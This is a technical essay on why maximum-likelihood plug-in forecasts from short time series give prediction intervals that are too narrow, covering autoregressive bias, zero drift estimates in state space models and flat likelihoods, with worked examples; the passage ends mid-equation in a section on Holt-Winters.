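# Parameter uncertainty in forecasts from short time series, and the limits of maximum likelihood

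## Short series, likelihood and forecast intervals: the background

Most statistical forecasts come from a model with a few unknown parameters, which the forecaster estimates from past data. Parameter uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains about their values after estimation. With thousands of observations it is usually negligible. In a short series, which here means about 30 to 100 observations, the estimates can be far from the true values, and a forecast that treats them as exact will tend to give too narrow a range for the future. Maximum likelihood is the usual estimation method, but the forecaster has to allow for the error in its estimates separately, and many never do. Bayesian methods allow for this error by averaging over the parameter values that are plausible given the data.

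Suppose an analyst has forty annual growth rates of a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the last of them 2.1 per cent. The analyst must give a range for next year's growth and another for growth in the tenth year ahead, each with a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The country could be the United States, where growth from 2021 to 2025 was 6.2, 2.5, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.1 per cent (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Real Gross Domestic Product*, 2026).

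### Where short series come from

Annual economic series are nearly always short. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Penn World Table version 11.0* (2025), a standard source for comparing economies, covers 185 countries from 1950 to 2023, so no country in it can have more than 73 annual growth rates. Business series are often just as short. Chapados (2014), in *Effective Bayesian Modeling of Groups of Related Count Time Series*, reports that many of the weekly and monthly demand series in supply-chain planning have about 30 to 100 observations. The public datasets that Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2021) collected for testing forecasting methods in *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* include 2,674 series of car-part sales with 51 observations each, 767 hospital series with 84 each, and the 645 yearly series of the M3 forecasting competition, which have between 20 and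 47. Researchers still test new methods on such data. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026), for example, uses the M3 series and yearly tourism series with as few as 11 values.

Waiting for more data seldom helps. An analyst with forty annual growth rates would need another forty years to double the sample, and a shop may well stop selling an item before its demand history reaches a hundred months. Adding older records, where they exist, is quicker and makes the parameter estimates more precise, but it also makes it harder to believe that the parameters stayed constant. The official American series begins in 1930 and gives 96 growth rates up to 2025. They range from −12.9 to 18.9 per cent because they include the Depression and the Second World War (U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product*, 2026). Few economists would want to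 assume that the same parameters apply to 1932, 1942 and next year. More generally, a textbook section, *Forecasting very long time series*, notes that real data do not come from the models that forecasters use. It says that a model is often a good enough approximation up to about 200 observations, but that the mismatch eventually begins to show as the series grows.

Parameter uncertainty does not disappear once a series reaches a particular length. The companion section *Forecasting very short time series* finds no justification for the minimum of 30 observations that some textbooks give for common time series models. The number needed depends on how many parameters the model has and how noisy the data are, and the only theoretical limit is that there must be more observations than parameters. The same section reports that an automatic selection procedure, applied to 144 competition series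 with fewer than 20 observations, chose a model with at most one estimated coefficient for 127 of them. Those series are shorter than the ones considered here.

### The likelihood and the plug-in forecast

A simple model for the growth rates is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which each value depends linearly on the one before it plus random noise:

$$y_t = \mu + \phi\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

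Here $y_t$ is growth in year $t$, $\mu$ is the long-run average, $\phi$ measures how much of this year's departure from the average carries over into next year, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a normally distributed shock with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\phi$ lies between −1 and 1, the process is stationary, meaning that the effect of any shock dies away and growth drifts back towards $\mu$. An AR(p) model uses the previous $p$ values instead of one.

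For any candidate triple $(\mu, \phi, \sigma)$, the model assigns a probability density to the forty numbers that actually occurred. The likelihood is this density read the other way round, with the data held fixed and the parameters free to vary. Taking the first observation as given, it is

$$L(\mu,\phi,\sigma) = \prod_{t=2}^{40} \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{[\,y_t-\mu-\phi(y_{t-1}-\mu)\,]^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

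The maximum-likelihood estimate is the triple that maximizes $L$. In this model, the estimates of $\mu$ and $\phi$ are the same as those from an ordinary least-squares regression of each year's growth on the previous year's.

A plug-in forecast computes the distribution of future values as if these estimates were the true parameters. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the estimates are $\hat\mu = 2.5$, $\hat\phi = 0.5$ and $\hat\sigma = 2$. After growth of 2.1 per cent, the forecast for next year centres on $2.5 + 0.5 \times (2.1 - 2.5) = 2.3$. The middle 90% of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the mean, so the interval runs from about −1.0 to 5.6 per cent. By the tenth year, today's growth has almost no effect on the forecast, which centres on 2.5. Shocks from the intervening years have accumulated, though each has partly faded, so the standard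 deviation rises to $\hat\sigma\sqrt{(1-\hat\phi^{20})/(1-\hat\phi^{2})} \approx 2.31$ and the interval becomes −1.3 to 6.3 per cent.

That calculation does not account for the three estimates having come from only forty numbers. The likelihood of a short series has a broad peak, and parameter values some distance from the maximum may explain the data almost as well. *Prediction Intervals*, a paper on investment modelling, describes a case in which past data oscillate within a narrow range. The fitting procedure may then produce a model that returns quickly to the middle of that range, even though the data could almost as plausibly have come from a process moving slowly towards a value far outside it. The two models may give similar forecasts for next year but very different ones for the tenth year.

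Plug-in forecasts remain common. *Neural Network-Based Estimation of Time-Dependent Parameters in AR(p) Processes* (2026) lets the coefficients of an autoregression vary over time. The intervals it derives reflect only future shocks, and the paper states that they leave out the error in the estimated parameters.

### Hidden states

Many forecasting models contain a second kind of unknown. In a state space model, the observations depend on an unobserved state that changes over time. For weekly sales of a spare part, the state might be the level of underlying demand, which drifts at random from week to week, and each week's sales equal that level plus noise. If sales jump from 20 to 30, the model attributes part of the jump to a rise in the level and the rest to noise. The split depends on two parameters, the variance of the drift and the variance of the noise. The next forecast will be close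 to 30 if the drift variance is large relative to the noise variance, and will stay near 20 if it is relatively small.

The standard formulas for such models account for uncertainty about the current level but treat the two variances as known. A forecaster who plugs in maximum-likelihood estimates of the variances therefore has the same problem as the analyst with the growth rates. Chapados makes this criticism of an earlier state space model for intermittent demand, whose maximum-likelihood fit does not reflect the parameter uncertainty of very short series. His own model belongs to the same family, and its hidden state, the logarithm of expected demand, follows an AR(1) process.

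### Prediction intervals and their coverage

The ranges computed above are prediction intervals, which should contain a future observation with a stated probability. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020) traces the term to a 1953 paper by Proschan, who wanted to distinguish it from "confidence interval", an interval for a fixed but unknown parameter such as $\mu$. People still confuse the two, and some textbooks have used "confidence interval" for both. The difference matters to people who use forecasts. *pintervals* (2026), which presents software for computing prediction intervals, observes that policymakers often care more about outcomes than about parameters.

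An interval of this kind also refers to one observation at one date. In *Prediction Intervals*, a survey chapter for practitioners, Chatfield (1998) warns against reading several such intervals as a joint statement about all their dates. If an analyst issued a separate 90% interval for each of the next ten years and misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be 65%.

The stated probability is the interval's nominal coverage. Its actual coverage is the share of future values that such intervals contain. To measure this by simulation, one fixes true values of $\mu$, $\phi$ and $\sigma$, generates many artificial forty-year histories together with the year that follows each, applies the same forecasting procedure to each history, and counts how often the interval contains the forty-first value. Tian and colleagues call a procedure exact if its actual coverage equals the nominal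 level whatever the true parameters, and conservative if its actual coverage never falls below that level. The plug-in method is generally neither, because it ignores the sampling error in the estimates. Helske and Nyblom (2015), in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, treat it as well known that plug-in intervals for autoregressions with normal shocks are too narrow and have actual coverage below the nominal level.

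Coverage in this sense is a property of the procedure. The single interval an analyst reports has its own probability of containing next year's figure, which varies with the data. Forty calm years may give an estimate of $\sigma$ that is too small and an interval that is much too narrow, while forty turbulent years from the same process give an interval that is too wide. *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (2021) distinguishes this conditional coverage, which is itself random, from unconditional coverage, which is the average over all the data sets the process could have produced. "Coverage" without qualification means unconditional coverage.

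### Four sources of forecast error

Estimation error is one of several reasons why forecasts miss. The forecasting blog Hyndsight, in *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), distinguishes four sources of uncertainty:

1. The random error term. Even someone who knew $\mu$, $\phi$ and $\sigma$ exactly could not know next year's shock.
2. The parameter estimates. Forty observations leave a range of values for all three.
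3. The choice of model. Growth might follow an AR(2), or have an average that drifts, and the data may not be able to tell.
4. The continuation of the process into the future. The economy that generated the forty growth rates may not be the one that generates the next ten.

Intervals from time series software generally account only for random error. Chatfield also attributes narrow intervals to shocks that do not follow a normal distribution, outliers, faulty records and, in models with explanatory variables, the need to forecast those variables. He cites the oil crisis of 1973 and the Gulf war of 1990 as examples of sudden change in the process.

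The subject here is the second source, the parameter estimates. Chatfield thinks it usually matters less than doubt about the model, except perhaps when the series is short, but probability theory can settle it more completely than the other sources. Once the forecaster has accepted a model, and for a Bayesian a prior as well, the allowance for estimated parameters can be calculated, whereas no calculation from forty growth rates can show whether the economy is about to change. Simulations from a known model isolate the first two sources, while a test on real data held back from the fitting picks up all four, so a shortfall found there does not measure parameter uncertainty alone.

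Hyndsight wrote in 2014 that simulation could account for uncertainty about the parameters and the choice of model, but that almost nobody did it because it took too much computing time. That reason is now much weaker. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, consider Bayesian forecasts feasible for virtually any problem, however large or complex.

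### Posterior probability and long-run coverage

A Bayesian analysis describes what is unknown about the parameters by a probability distribution. The prior is that distribution before the data are taken into account. The posterior is the distribution afterwards, and it is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood. The posterior predictive distribution is the distribution of future values averaged over the posterior. Writing $\theta$ for all the parameters together, $y_{1:n}$ for the $n$ observations and $h$ for the number of steps ahead, it is

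$$p(y_{n+h} \mid y_{1:n}) = \int p(y_{n+h} \mid \theta, y_{1:n})\; p(\theta \mid y_{1:n})\, d\theta .$$

The first factor under the integral is the forecast for one set of parameter values, and the second is the posterior weight on those values. A plug-in forecast uses only the first factor, at $\theta = \hat\theta$. Tian and colleagues find a predictive distribution of the integral's form, for a yes-or-no outcome, in a 1774 memoir by Laplace.

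A 90% interval from this distribution means something different from an interval with 90% coverage. Given the forty observed growth rates, the model and the prior, next year's figure lies in the Bayesian interval with probability 0.9. Coverage is how often the procedure's intervals would contain the next figure across all the histories that might have occurred, with the parameters held fixed.

Neither property guarantees the other. If the parameters were drawn from the analyst's prior and the data were then generated from the model, Bayesian 90% intervals would contain the future value exactly 90% of the time on average over those draws. For a particular set of parameters, the coverage can be higher or lower. If the prior concentrates on values of $\phi$ near 0.3, the intervals will probably contain the future value less than 90% of the time in an economy where $\phi$ is 0.9, even if every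 calculation is correct.

Posterior probability and long-run coverage sometimes agree. Tian and colleagues prove that for independent observations from a normal distribution, or from any other family with one parameter for location and one for scale, a prior proportional to $1/\sigma$ gives Bayesian prediction bounds with exact coverage at every sample size. The theorem doesn't apply to autoregressions, because their observations depend on one another. We therefore need posterior probability to construct an interval and long-run coverage to check how the method behaves when the prior is somewhat wrong.

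## What a maximum-likelihood forecast leaves out

The law of total variance, a standard identity in probability, shows what a forecaster loses by plugging in estimates instead of averaging over the posterior. It splits the variance of a future value in two:

$$
\operatorname{Var}(y_{n+h}\mid y_{1:n}) \;=\; \underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(y_{n+h}\mid\theta,\,y_{1:n})\big]}_{\text{noise term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[y_{n+h}\mid\theta,\,y_{1:n}]\big)}_{\text{parameter term}}
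$$

The outer mean and variance are taken over the posterior of $\theta$. The noise term is the variance that future shocks would cause if the parameters were known, averaged over the posterior. The parameter term measures how much the forecast mean varies across the posterior.

A plug-in forecast has no parameter term, because a single $\hat\theta$ gives a single centre. It also replaces the average in the noise term with the variance at $\hat\theta$, which is usually too small when the series is short.

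### The parameter term in an autoregression

The same split can be made without a prior, by working out how much the parameter estimates would vary from sample to sample and how far that variation would move the forecast. Cooley and Parke (1987) set this out for the AR(1) model in *Likelihood and Other Approaches to Prediction in Dynamic Models*. Econometricians call the plug-in forecast the "certainty equivalence" forecast, a name that Cooley and Parke describe as "hopeful rather than based on any formal equivalence".

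For an AR(1) with long-run mean $\mu$, the forecast $h$ steps ahead centres on $\mu + \phi^h(y_n-\mu)$. Small errors in $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\phi$ shift that centre roughly in proportion to its derivatives, so the variance of the forecast error is approximately

$$
\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\phi^{2h}}{1-\phi^2} \;+\; (1-\phi^h)^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) \;+\; h^2\phi^{2h-2}(y_n-\mu)^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi).
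$$

Everything after the first fraction is the parameter term. In large samples $\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)$ is about $\sigma^2/[n(1-\phi)^2]$ and $\operatorname{Var}(\hat\phi)$ about $(1-\phi^2)/n$.

For the forty growth rates, with $\hat\mu=2.5$, $\hat\phi=0.5$ and $\hat\sigma=2$, these formulas give standard errors of about 0.63 for the mean and 0.14 for $\phi$. In the tenth year the noise term is 5.33 and the parameter term is 0.40. Including the parameter term raises the standard deviation from 2.31 to 2.39 and widens the 90% interval from [−1.3, 6.3] to [−1.4, 6.4] per cent, a difference few users of the forecast would notice.

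However, the allowance for parameter uncertainty depends on how far the latest growth rate is from the average. Growth of 2.1 per cent is close to the average, so an error in $\hat\phi$ has little effect on next year's forecast. If the economy had instead shrunk by 5 per cent, the same error would be multiplied by a gap of 7.5 points from the average, and the standard deviation of next year's forecast would rise from 2 to about 2.27.

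This calculation is still optimistic because it treats $\hat\sigma$ as the true value and assumes that $\hat\phi$ is right on average. It is also only a linear approximation. Two or more steps ahead, the forecast error contains the product of the error in $\hat\phi$ and a future shock, so its distribution is not normal even when the shocks are.

### An exact calculation for normal data

With independent normal observations, no approximation is necessary. Suppose $y_1,\dots,y_n$ come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The maximum-likelihood estimates are the sample mean $\bar y$ and

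$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n (y_t-\bar y)^2 .$$

The plug-in 95% interval for the next observation is $\bar y \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma$. The error $y_{n+1}-\bar y$ has variance $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$, of which $\sigma^2$ is the noise term and $\sigma^2/n$ the parameter term. Let $s^2$ be the sum of squares divided by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which makes it correct on average. Then

$$\frac{y_{n+1}-\bar y}{s\sqrt{1+1/n}}$$

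follows a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. This bell-shaped curve has heavier tails than the normal, because its denominator contains an estimate.

The argument carries over to a regression with $k$ fitted coefficients, counting the intercept. The variance of the forecast error is then $\sigma^2$ times one plus the leverage, a measure of how unusual the explanatory variables are at the forecast point. Across the points in the sample, leverage averages $k/n$. At a point of average leverage, the plug-in interval contains the new observation with probability

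$$
P\!\left(|t_{n-k}| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{n-k}{n+k}}\right).
$$

| Observations | k = 1 (mean only) | k = 3 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 93.2% | 91.2% | 87.7% |
| 50 | 93.9% | 92.9% | 91.1% |
| 100 | 94.5% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

A nominal 95% forecast interval from a model with six coefficients fitted to thirty observations misses about 12% of the time. With a hundred observations and only a mean to estimate, it misses about 5.5%. These figures are exact for regressions on fixed explanatory variables but only a guide for autoregressions, whose explanatory variables are earlier values of the series.

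The plug-in interval is too narrow because it leaves out three corrections. First, dividing the sum of squares by $n$ makes the variance estimate too low on average, because the coefficients were fitted to the same data. Second, the multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and ignores the error that remains in the variance estimate after this bias is corrected. The larger t quantile accounts for that error. Third, the interval makes no allowance for error in the coefficients. The table below shows how much each correction would widen the interval when $n=30$.

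| Correction | k = 1 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by n − k instead of n | 2% | 12% |
| Use the t quantile instead of 1.96 | 4% | 5% |
| Allow for error in the coefficients | 2% | 10% |
| All together | 8% | 29% |

The choice of quantile is the most important of the three corrections when there is one coefficient and the least important when there are six. With six, the parameter term in the narrow sense accounts for only about a third of the total. Making the corrections in the order listed, again with six coefficients, raises coverage from 87.7% to 91.4%, then to 92.8%, and finally to 95%. Standard regression software makes all three, so its prediction intervals are exact under the assumptions of this example. Time series software generally does not account for error in the coefficients.

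For moderate $n$, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval falls short by about $0.23\,(k+1.2)/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $k$ is the number of coefficients. The shortfall is proportional to $1/n$ and rises almost in proportion to $k$. The approximation is too low when the shortfall is large. With thirty observations and six coefficients, it gives 5.5 percentage points, while the exact figure is 7.3.

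Tian and colleagues recount that Fisher constructed an interval for a new normal observation in 1935 and that Proschan named such intervals in 1953. The correct interval is $\bar y \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+1/n}$, where $t$ is the 97.5% point of the t distribution.

The same problem arises whenever an analyst estimates a variance from few data and then treats it as known. In meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, the usual plug-in interval for the effect in a new study depends on an estimate of how much true effects vary between studies. That estimate is imprecise when there are few studies. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) attributes coverage well below the nominal level to ignoring this imprecision.

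For more general models, Tian and colleagues give an expansion that holds under smoothness conditions. They consider a one-sided bound, which the future value should stay below with probability $1-\alpha$. If the estimator has bias $a/n$ and variance $b/n$, the actual probability is

$$
1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n}\left(a\,\kappa' + \tfrac12\, b\,\kappa''\right)
$$

plus smaller terms. Here $\kappa$ is the probability that the future value falls below the bound, viewed as a function of the estimate from which the analyst computed it, and the primes denote its first and second derivatives. The formula is for one parameter. Bias and variance enter at the same rate, so an analyst who allows for the scatter of the estimates but ignores their bias has dealt with only part of an error of order $1/n$. In autoregressions the bias is considerable.

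### Persistence comes out too low

The estimate of $\phi$ in a short AR(1) series is on average too close to zero for the positive values typical of economic data. When the model includes an unknown mean, the bias is approximately

$$
E[\hat\phi]-\phi \;\approx\; -\frac{1+3\phi}{n}.
$$

van Giersbergen (2004), in *On the Effect of Deterministic Terms on the Bias in Stable AR Models*, traces the result to two papers of 1954, one by Kendall and one by Marriott and Pope. It concerns least squares, which here gives the same estimate as maximum likelihood.

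Part of the bias, $-(1+\phi)/n$, comes from estimating the mean. A sample average always lies in the middle of the data. If growth was above its true long-run average for most of forty years, the sample average will be too high, and growth will seem to have kept returning to it.

The remaining $-2\phi/n$ would be there even if the analyst knew the mean. With the mean at zero, the estimation error is

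$$
\hat\phi-\phi=\frac{\sum_t y_{t-1}\varepsilon_t}{\sum_t y_{t-1}^2}.
$$

Shocks that push the series further from its mean make the numerator positive, but they also make later values larger, which increases the denominator and shrinks the error. When shocks pull the series back toward its mean, the numerator is negative and the denominator stays small, so negative errors are larger than positive ones.

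Take $\phi=0.9$ and $n=30$. The formula gives a bias of −0.12, so a typical estimate is about 0.78. Even if the analyst has $\sigma$ exactly right, the forecast standard deviation computed with 0.78 is too small at every horizon beyond the first:

| Steps ahead | True standard deviation (σ = 1) | Computed with φ = 0.78 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.27 | 6% |
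| 5 | 1.85 | 1.52 | 18% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.58 | 26% |

A nominal 95% interval that is correctly centred but 26% too narrow would contain the tenth value only about 85% of the time. The interval is too narrow because the lower value of $\phi$ makes each shock die out too quickly. After ten steps, 35% of a shock remains if $\phi$ is 0.9, but only 8% if it is 0.78.

Adding a linear trend to the model makes the bias worse. Van Giersbergen shows that it doubles the part due to the mean, so the total becomes $-(2+4\phi)/n$ and the typical estimate in this example falls to about 0.71. His simulations with 25, 50 and 100 observations support the doubling, even for values of $\phi$ near 1. But he warns that the formulas for the absolute bias can be quite inaccurate for such values, so 0.78 is a rough figure.

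The formula works well at a hundred observations. Cooley and Parke simulated an AR(1) with $\phi=0.9$ and $n=100$ and found a bias of −0.038, where the formula predicts −0.037. The standard error was 0.057. The bias shrinks like $1/n$ and the standard error like $1/\sqrt n$, so the bias is larger relative to the standard error in shorter series.

Their ten-step plug-in standard deviation averaged 2.00, which is 7% below the true value of 2.15. Putting the average estimate of 0.862 into the formula would suggest a shortfall of 11%. The actual average shortfall is smaller because an estimate above 0.862 raises the forecast standard deviation more than an estimate equally far below 0.862 lowers it. The 26% in the example above is also the shortfall at a typical estimate, so the average over many samples would be somewhat smaller.

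Ledolter (2009), in *Estimation Bias in the First-Order Autoregressive Model*, found in simulations that the bias matters little for point forecasts but makes intervals too narrow beyond one step. Cooley and Parke started their forecasts from 5 in a process with mean zero, more than two standard deviations out. From there the true ten-step centre is 1.74, and the average plug-in centre was 1.36. The two findings are compatible because an error in $\phi$ moves the centre in proportion to the distance from the mean, and most series are usually closer to the mean than that. An analyst forecasting from the bottom of a deep recession has more reason to worry, because the plug-in forecast will probably show too fast a recovery.

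Longer autoregressions have the same problem. According to *A Fixed Point Characterization for Bias of Autoregressive Estimators* (Stine and Shaman, 1989), least-squares estimates for an autoregression of any known order have a bias of order $1/n$, except when the data come from one particular model for that order. For the AR(1) with unknown mean, the bias formula gives the exception as $\phi=-1/3$. In that model, growth above the average one year tends to be followed by growth slightly below it the next, which is true of few annual economic series. Analysts can correct for the bias by formula or by resampling, but the plug-in method includes no correction.

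### Drift estimated as exactly zero

State space models can fail more abruptly. The simplest one for the spare-part example is the local level model,

$$
y_t=\mu_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\eta_t,
$$

where $\mu_t$ is the underlying level of demand, $\varepsilon_t$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\eta_t$ is the weekly change in the level, with variance $q\sigma^2$. Besides governing how quickly forecasts respond to new sales figures, the ratio $q$ determines how fast the forecast interval widens, because $h$ weeks of drift add $hq\sigma^2$ to the variance.

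The maximum-likelihood estimate of $q$ is often exactly zero, even though the level drifts. If the data happen to show no more slow movement than pure noise would produce, the likelihood falls steadily as $q$ rises from zero, and because a variance can't be negative, the maximum is at zero. An analyst who plugs in that estimate is forecasting from a fixed level, so the forecast is the average of all past weeks, however old, and the interval is no wider for next year than for next week.

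*On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component in the Local Level Model* (Shephard and Harvey, 1990) showed that how often the drift's standard deviation is estimated as zero depends on how the software handles the unknown starting level. A program can treat the starting level as another constant and maximize over it, which gives the profile likelihood, or average over it, which gives the marginal likelihood. *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (Stock and Watson, 1998) computed the probability of a zero estimate for both. The results depend on a single number $\lambda$, the length of the series multiplied by the ratio of the drift's standard deviation to that of the noise.

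| λ | Zero estimate, profile likelihood | Zero estimate, marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no drift) | 96% | 66% |
| 5 | 65% | 35% |
| 10 | 30% | 13% |
| 20 | 7% | 2% |

Stock and Watson simulated these large-sample limits with 500 observations, but an older experiment suggests that they also hold in short series. The week-to-week changes of a local level model follow a first-order moving average, so each change is the current shock plus a multiple of the previous shock. If the multiple is −1, the level does not drift.

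*Distribution of the ML Estimator of an MA(1) and a Local Level Model* (Shephard, 1993) describes a simulation in which Ansley and Newbold fitted such moving averages to 10,000 series of 50 observations with a true multiple of −0.9. They found 3,278 estimates between −0.99 and −1. They believed that none of these could be exactly −1, but Cryer and Ledolter later showed that they were wrong. In the local level model, a multiple of −0.9 with 50 observations corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 5.3, for which the marginal-likelihood column implies a zero estimate about a third of the time, close to the 33% of simulated estimates that fell between −0.99 and −1.

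Suppose a spare part has thirty weeks of sales, the noise has a standard deviation of 6 units, and the weekly change in the level has a standard deviation of 1 unit, so that $\lambda=5$. For someone who knows the current level, the true forecast standard deviation is $\sqrt{36+10}\approx 6.8$ units ten weeks ahead and 7.9 units half a year ahead. An analyst who estimates the drift as zero would put the forecast standard deviation near 6 at both dates. Stock and Watson's limits suggest that the drift estimate would be zero in roughly a third of such series with the marginal likelihood, and in about two thirds with the profile likelihood.

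An estimate of zero drift can hide uncertainty about a trend. "Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model" (Stock and Watson, 1998) used 195 quarterly growth rates of American GDP per head, from 1947 to 1995, to test whether trend growth had changed. The series was not short, but the drift in the trend was small. The profile-likelihood estimate of the drift's standard deviation was zero, which implies trend growth of 1.8% a year throughout. One of the paper's alternative estimates, designed to be too high as often as too low, was 0.13, which implies a decline from about 2.25% in the 1950s to 1.36% in the early 1990s. Its 90% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.62, so the data were consistent with both a constant trend and a large slowdown. A plug-in forecast from the profile likelihood would have been 1.8%, with no uncertainty about the trend.

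Estimators that avoid a variance estimate of zero require careful use. Buncic (2021) examines an influential application of Stock and Watson's method, in which Holston, Laubach and Williams estimated the natural rate of interest, the real rate consistent with an economy in balance. He shows that they implemented the method incorrectly, which made the estimated drift spuriously large and exaggerated the downward trend in the natural rate. Analysts can instead use a prior that keeps the variance away from zero, but they must choose it carefully too.

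### Flat likelihoods and several peaks

A zero estimate is easy to spot, but a maximum-likelihood estimate can also look ordinary and still be unreliable, because a wide range of other values fits the data almost as well.

Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, studied this in a model only slightly more complex than the local level model. The hidden state follows an AR(1) with coefficient 0.7, and each observation equals the state plus a measurement error with standard deviation 0.1. They varied the size of the shocks to the state from a tenth to ten times that of the measurement error, simulated 200 series of 100 observations for each setting, and estimated the three parameters by maximum likelihood. Many estimates were far from the true values, and their distributions often had two peaks. Estimates of the autoregressive coefficient and of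 the measurement error's standard deviation tended to cluster near zero.

In 29.6% of the simulations, errors in the estimated states were at least 50% larger than they would have been with the true parameters. The researchers examined the likelihood for some of these cases and found flat stretches and sometimes two peaks.

The problem was worst when measurement error was large compared with the shocks to the state, which is also when people most need a state space model. The observations then look almost like pure noise. When the shocks are tiny, a state with coefficient 0.7 produces nearly the same data as one with coefficient 0.2, so the two are hard to tell apart.

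Outside information about the measurement error helped. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues fixed it at its true value, the share of bad cases fell from 29.6% to 5.0%. More data also helped, but even 500 observations did not remove the problem. Bayesian estimates of the same model were also often biased, although they did not cluster at zero. Averaging over a posterior can't supply information that the data lack, but it can keep the analyst from reporting an arbitrary point on a flat stretch of the likelihood as if it fit the data clearly better than the points around it.

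Separate peaks in the likelihood seem to be less common than flat stretches, at least in the local level model. For each of several lengths and drift ratios, Shephard simulated 5,000 series and searched their likelihoods for local maxima. There was more than one in about 1% or fewer of the series with 50 observations, and in at most 2.5% of those with 10. When a likelihood has two peaks, a fitting routine may stop at either, depending on where it starts.

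An analyst could add an approximate term for parameter uncertainty to the plug-in variance, using the standard errors that software normally derives from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its maximum. These standard errors assume that the likelihood has the shape of a normal curve, so they are unreliable when it is flat or has several peaks. The curvature at one peak carries no information about another, and the normal shape does not apply when the maximum is on a boundary. In many of the problem cases that Auger-Méthé and colleagues examined, confidence intervals computed this way excluded the true value.

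Even a well-behaved autoregression has a milder version of this problem. Cooley and Parke observed that the estimated standard error of $\hat\phi$ was considerably smaller when $\hat\phi$ was too high than when it was too low, so an estimate's apparent precision depends partly on the direction of its error.

### When the loss is large, and when it is not

The loss from plugging in estimated parameters grows with the forecast horizon, and it grows faster in persistent series. In a one-step AR(1) forecast, an error in the estimated mean is multiplied by $1-\phi$. Many steps ahead, the forecast has settled at the estimated mean and so includes the full error. The mean of a persistent series is also hard to estimate, because neighbouring observations largely repeat the same information.

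For thirty observations, averaging over the possible last values of the series, the formula gives a parameter term about 7% as large as the noise term one step ahead, whatever the value of $\phi$. Ten steps ahead, the figure is 10% if $\phi$ is 0.5 and 41% if $\phi$ is 0.9. The large-sample variances behind these percentages are rough for so short and persistent a series, but the difference between 10% and 41% is too large for the approximation to explain. The downward bias in $\hat\phi$ adds further error, which is also worst at long horizons. *A note on simultaneous calibrated prediction intervals for time series*, by Fonseca, Giummolè and Vidoni, likewise reports that plug-in limits became less accurate as the autoregressive coefficient approached 1, in simulated series of 20 observations.

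One of Cooley and Parke's experiments isolates the parameter term by removing the noise. They took an AR(1) with $\phi=0.9$ and 100 past observations, added one unit to the model's constant in every future period, and set all future shocks to zero. The outcome then depends only on the true parameters, and after twenty periods it is 8.78. The plug-in forecast averaged 7.46 and had no spread. Allowing for sampling error in the coefficients gave a standard deviation of 0.37 after five periods, 1.08 after ten and 2.23 after twenty. Future shocks would have contributed standard deviations of 1.85, 2.15 and 2.28 at the same horizons. The parameter term would therefore have added little to the total spread at five periods, but by twenty it was about as large as the noise. The experiment concerns the effect of a lasting policy change, which depends much more heavily on the parameters than an ordinary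 forecast does.

Each extra coefficient also adds to the loss, as the normal example showed. If the analyst uses the same data to choose which coefficients to include and to estimate them, a loss calculated from $k$, the number of coefficients in the final model, will be too low.

Longer series reduce all of these errors, though not all at the same rate. The parameter term and the bias in $\hat\phi$ shrink roughly as $1/n$, so doubling the data about halves them. A zero estimate of the drift becomes rare in long enough series. With 200 observations instead of 50, Ansley and Newbold's moving average would have a $\lambda$ of about 21, and the probability of a zero estimate would drop from a third to about 2%. Shephard found that the estimator's distribution can still be slow to approach the textbook normal in these models.

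The case for maximum likelihood is strong in large samples. Under standard conditions, the estimates converge to the true values, and no well-behaved alternative has a smaller large-sample variance. The plug-in forecast then loses almost nothing. With a thousand observations and six coefficients, the nominal 95% interval in the normal example covers 94.8% of outcomes, and errors in the model will almost certainly matter more than the 0.2-point shortfall.

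Plug-in forecasts from short series go wrong because they treat the estimated parameters as known, not because the likelihood is at fault. For thirty normal observations, the exact interval uses the same $\bar y$ and $\hat\sigma$ as the plug-in interval but multiplies $\hat\sigma$ by 2.11 instead of 1.96. With six coefficients, the multiplier at a point of average leverage is 2.53. In harder cases no single multiplier can correct the interval, because the maximum itself may be misleading, for example when it puts a drift variance at zero. The rest of the likelihood function still shows which other values fit the data nearly as well, and a Bayesian analysis keeps that information while the plug-in method discards it.

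## How far the intervals fall short, and when it matters

Normal regressions have exact coverage figures, but most forecasting models do not, so researchers measure their shortfall by simulation. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2001, did this for additive Holt-Winters, a method that businesses use widely for seasonal data. It keeps a running level $\ell$, a growth rate $b$ and a seasonal factor $c$ for each quarter or month, and revises them after every observation:

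$$
y_t=\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}+c_{t-m}+\varepsilon_t,
$$
$$
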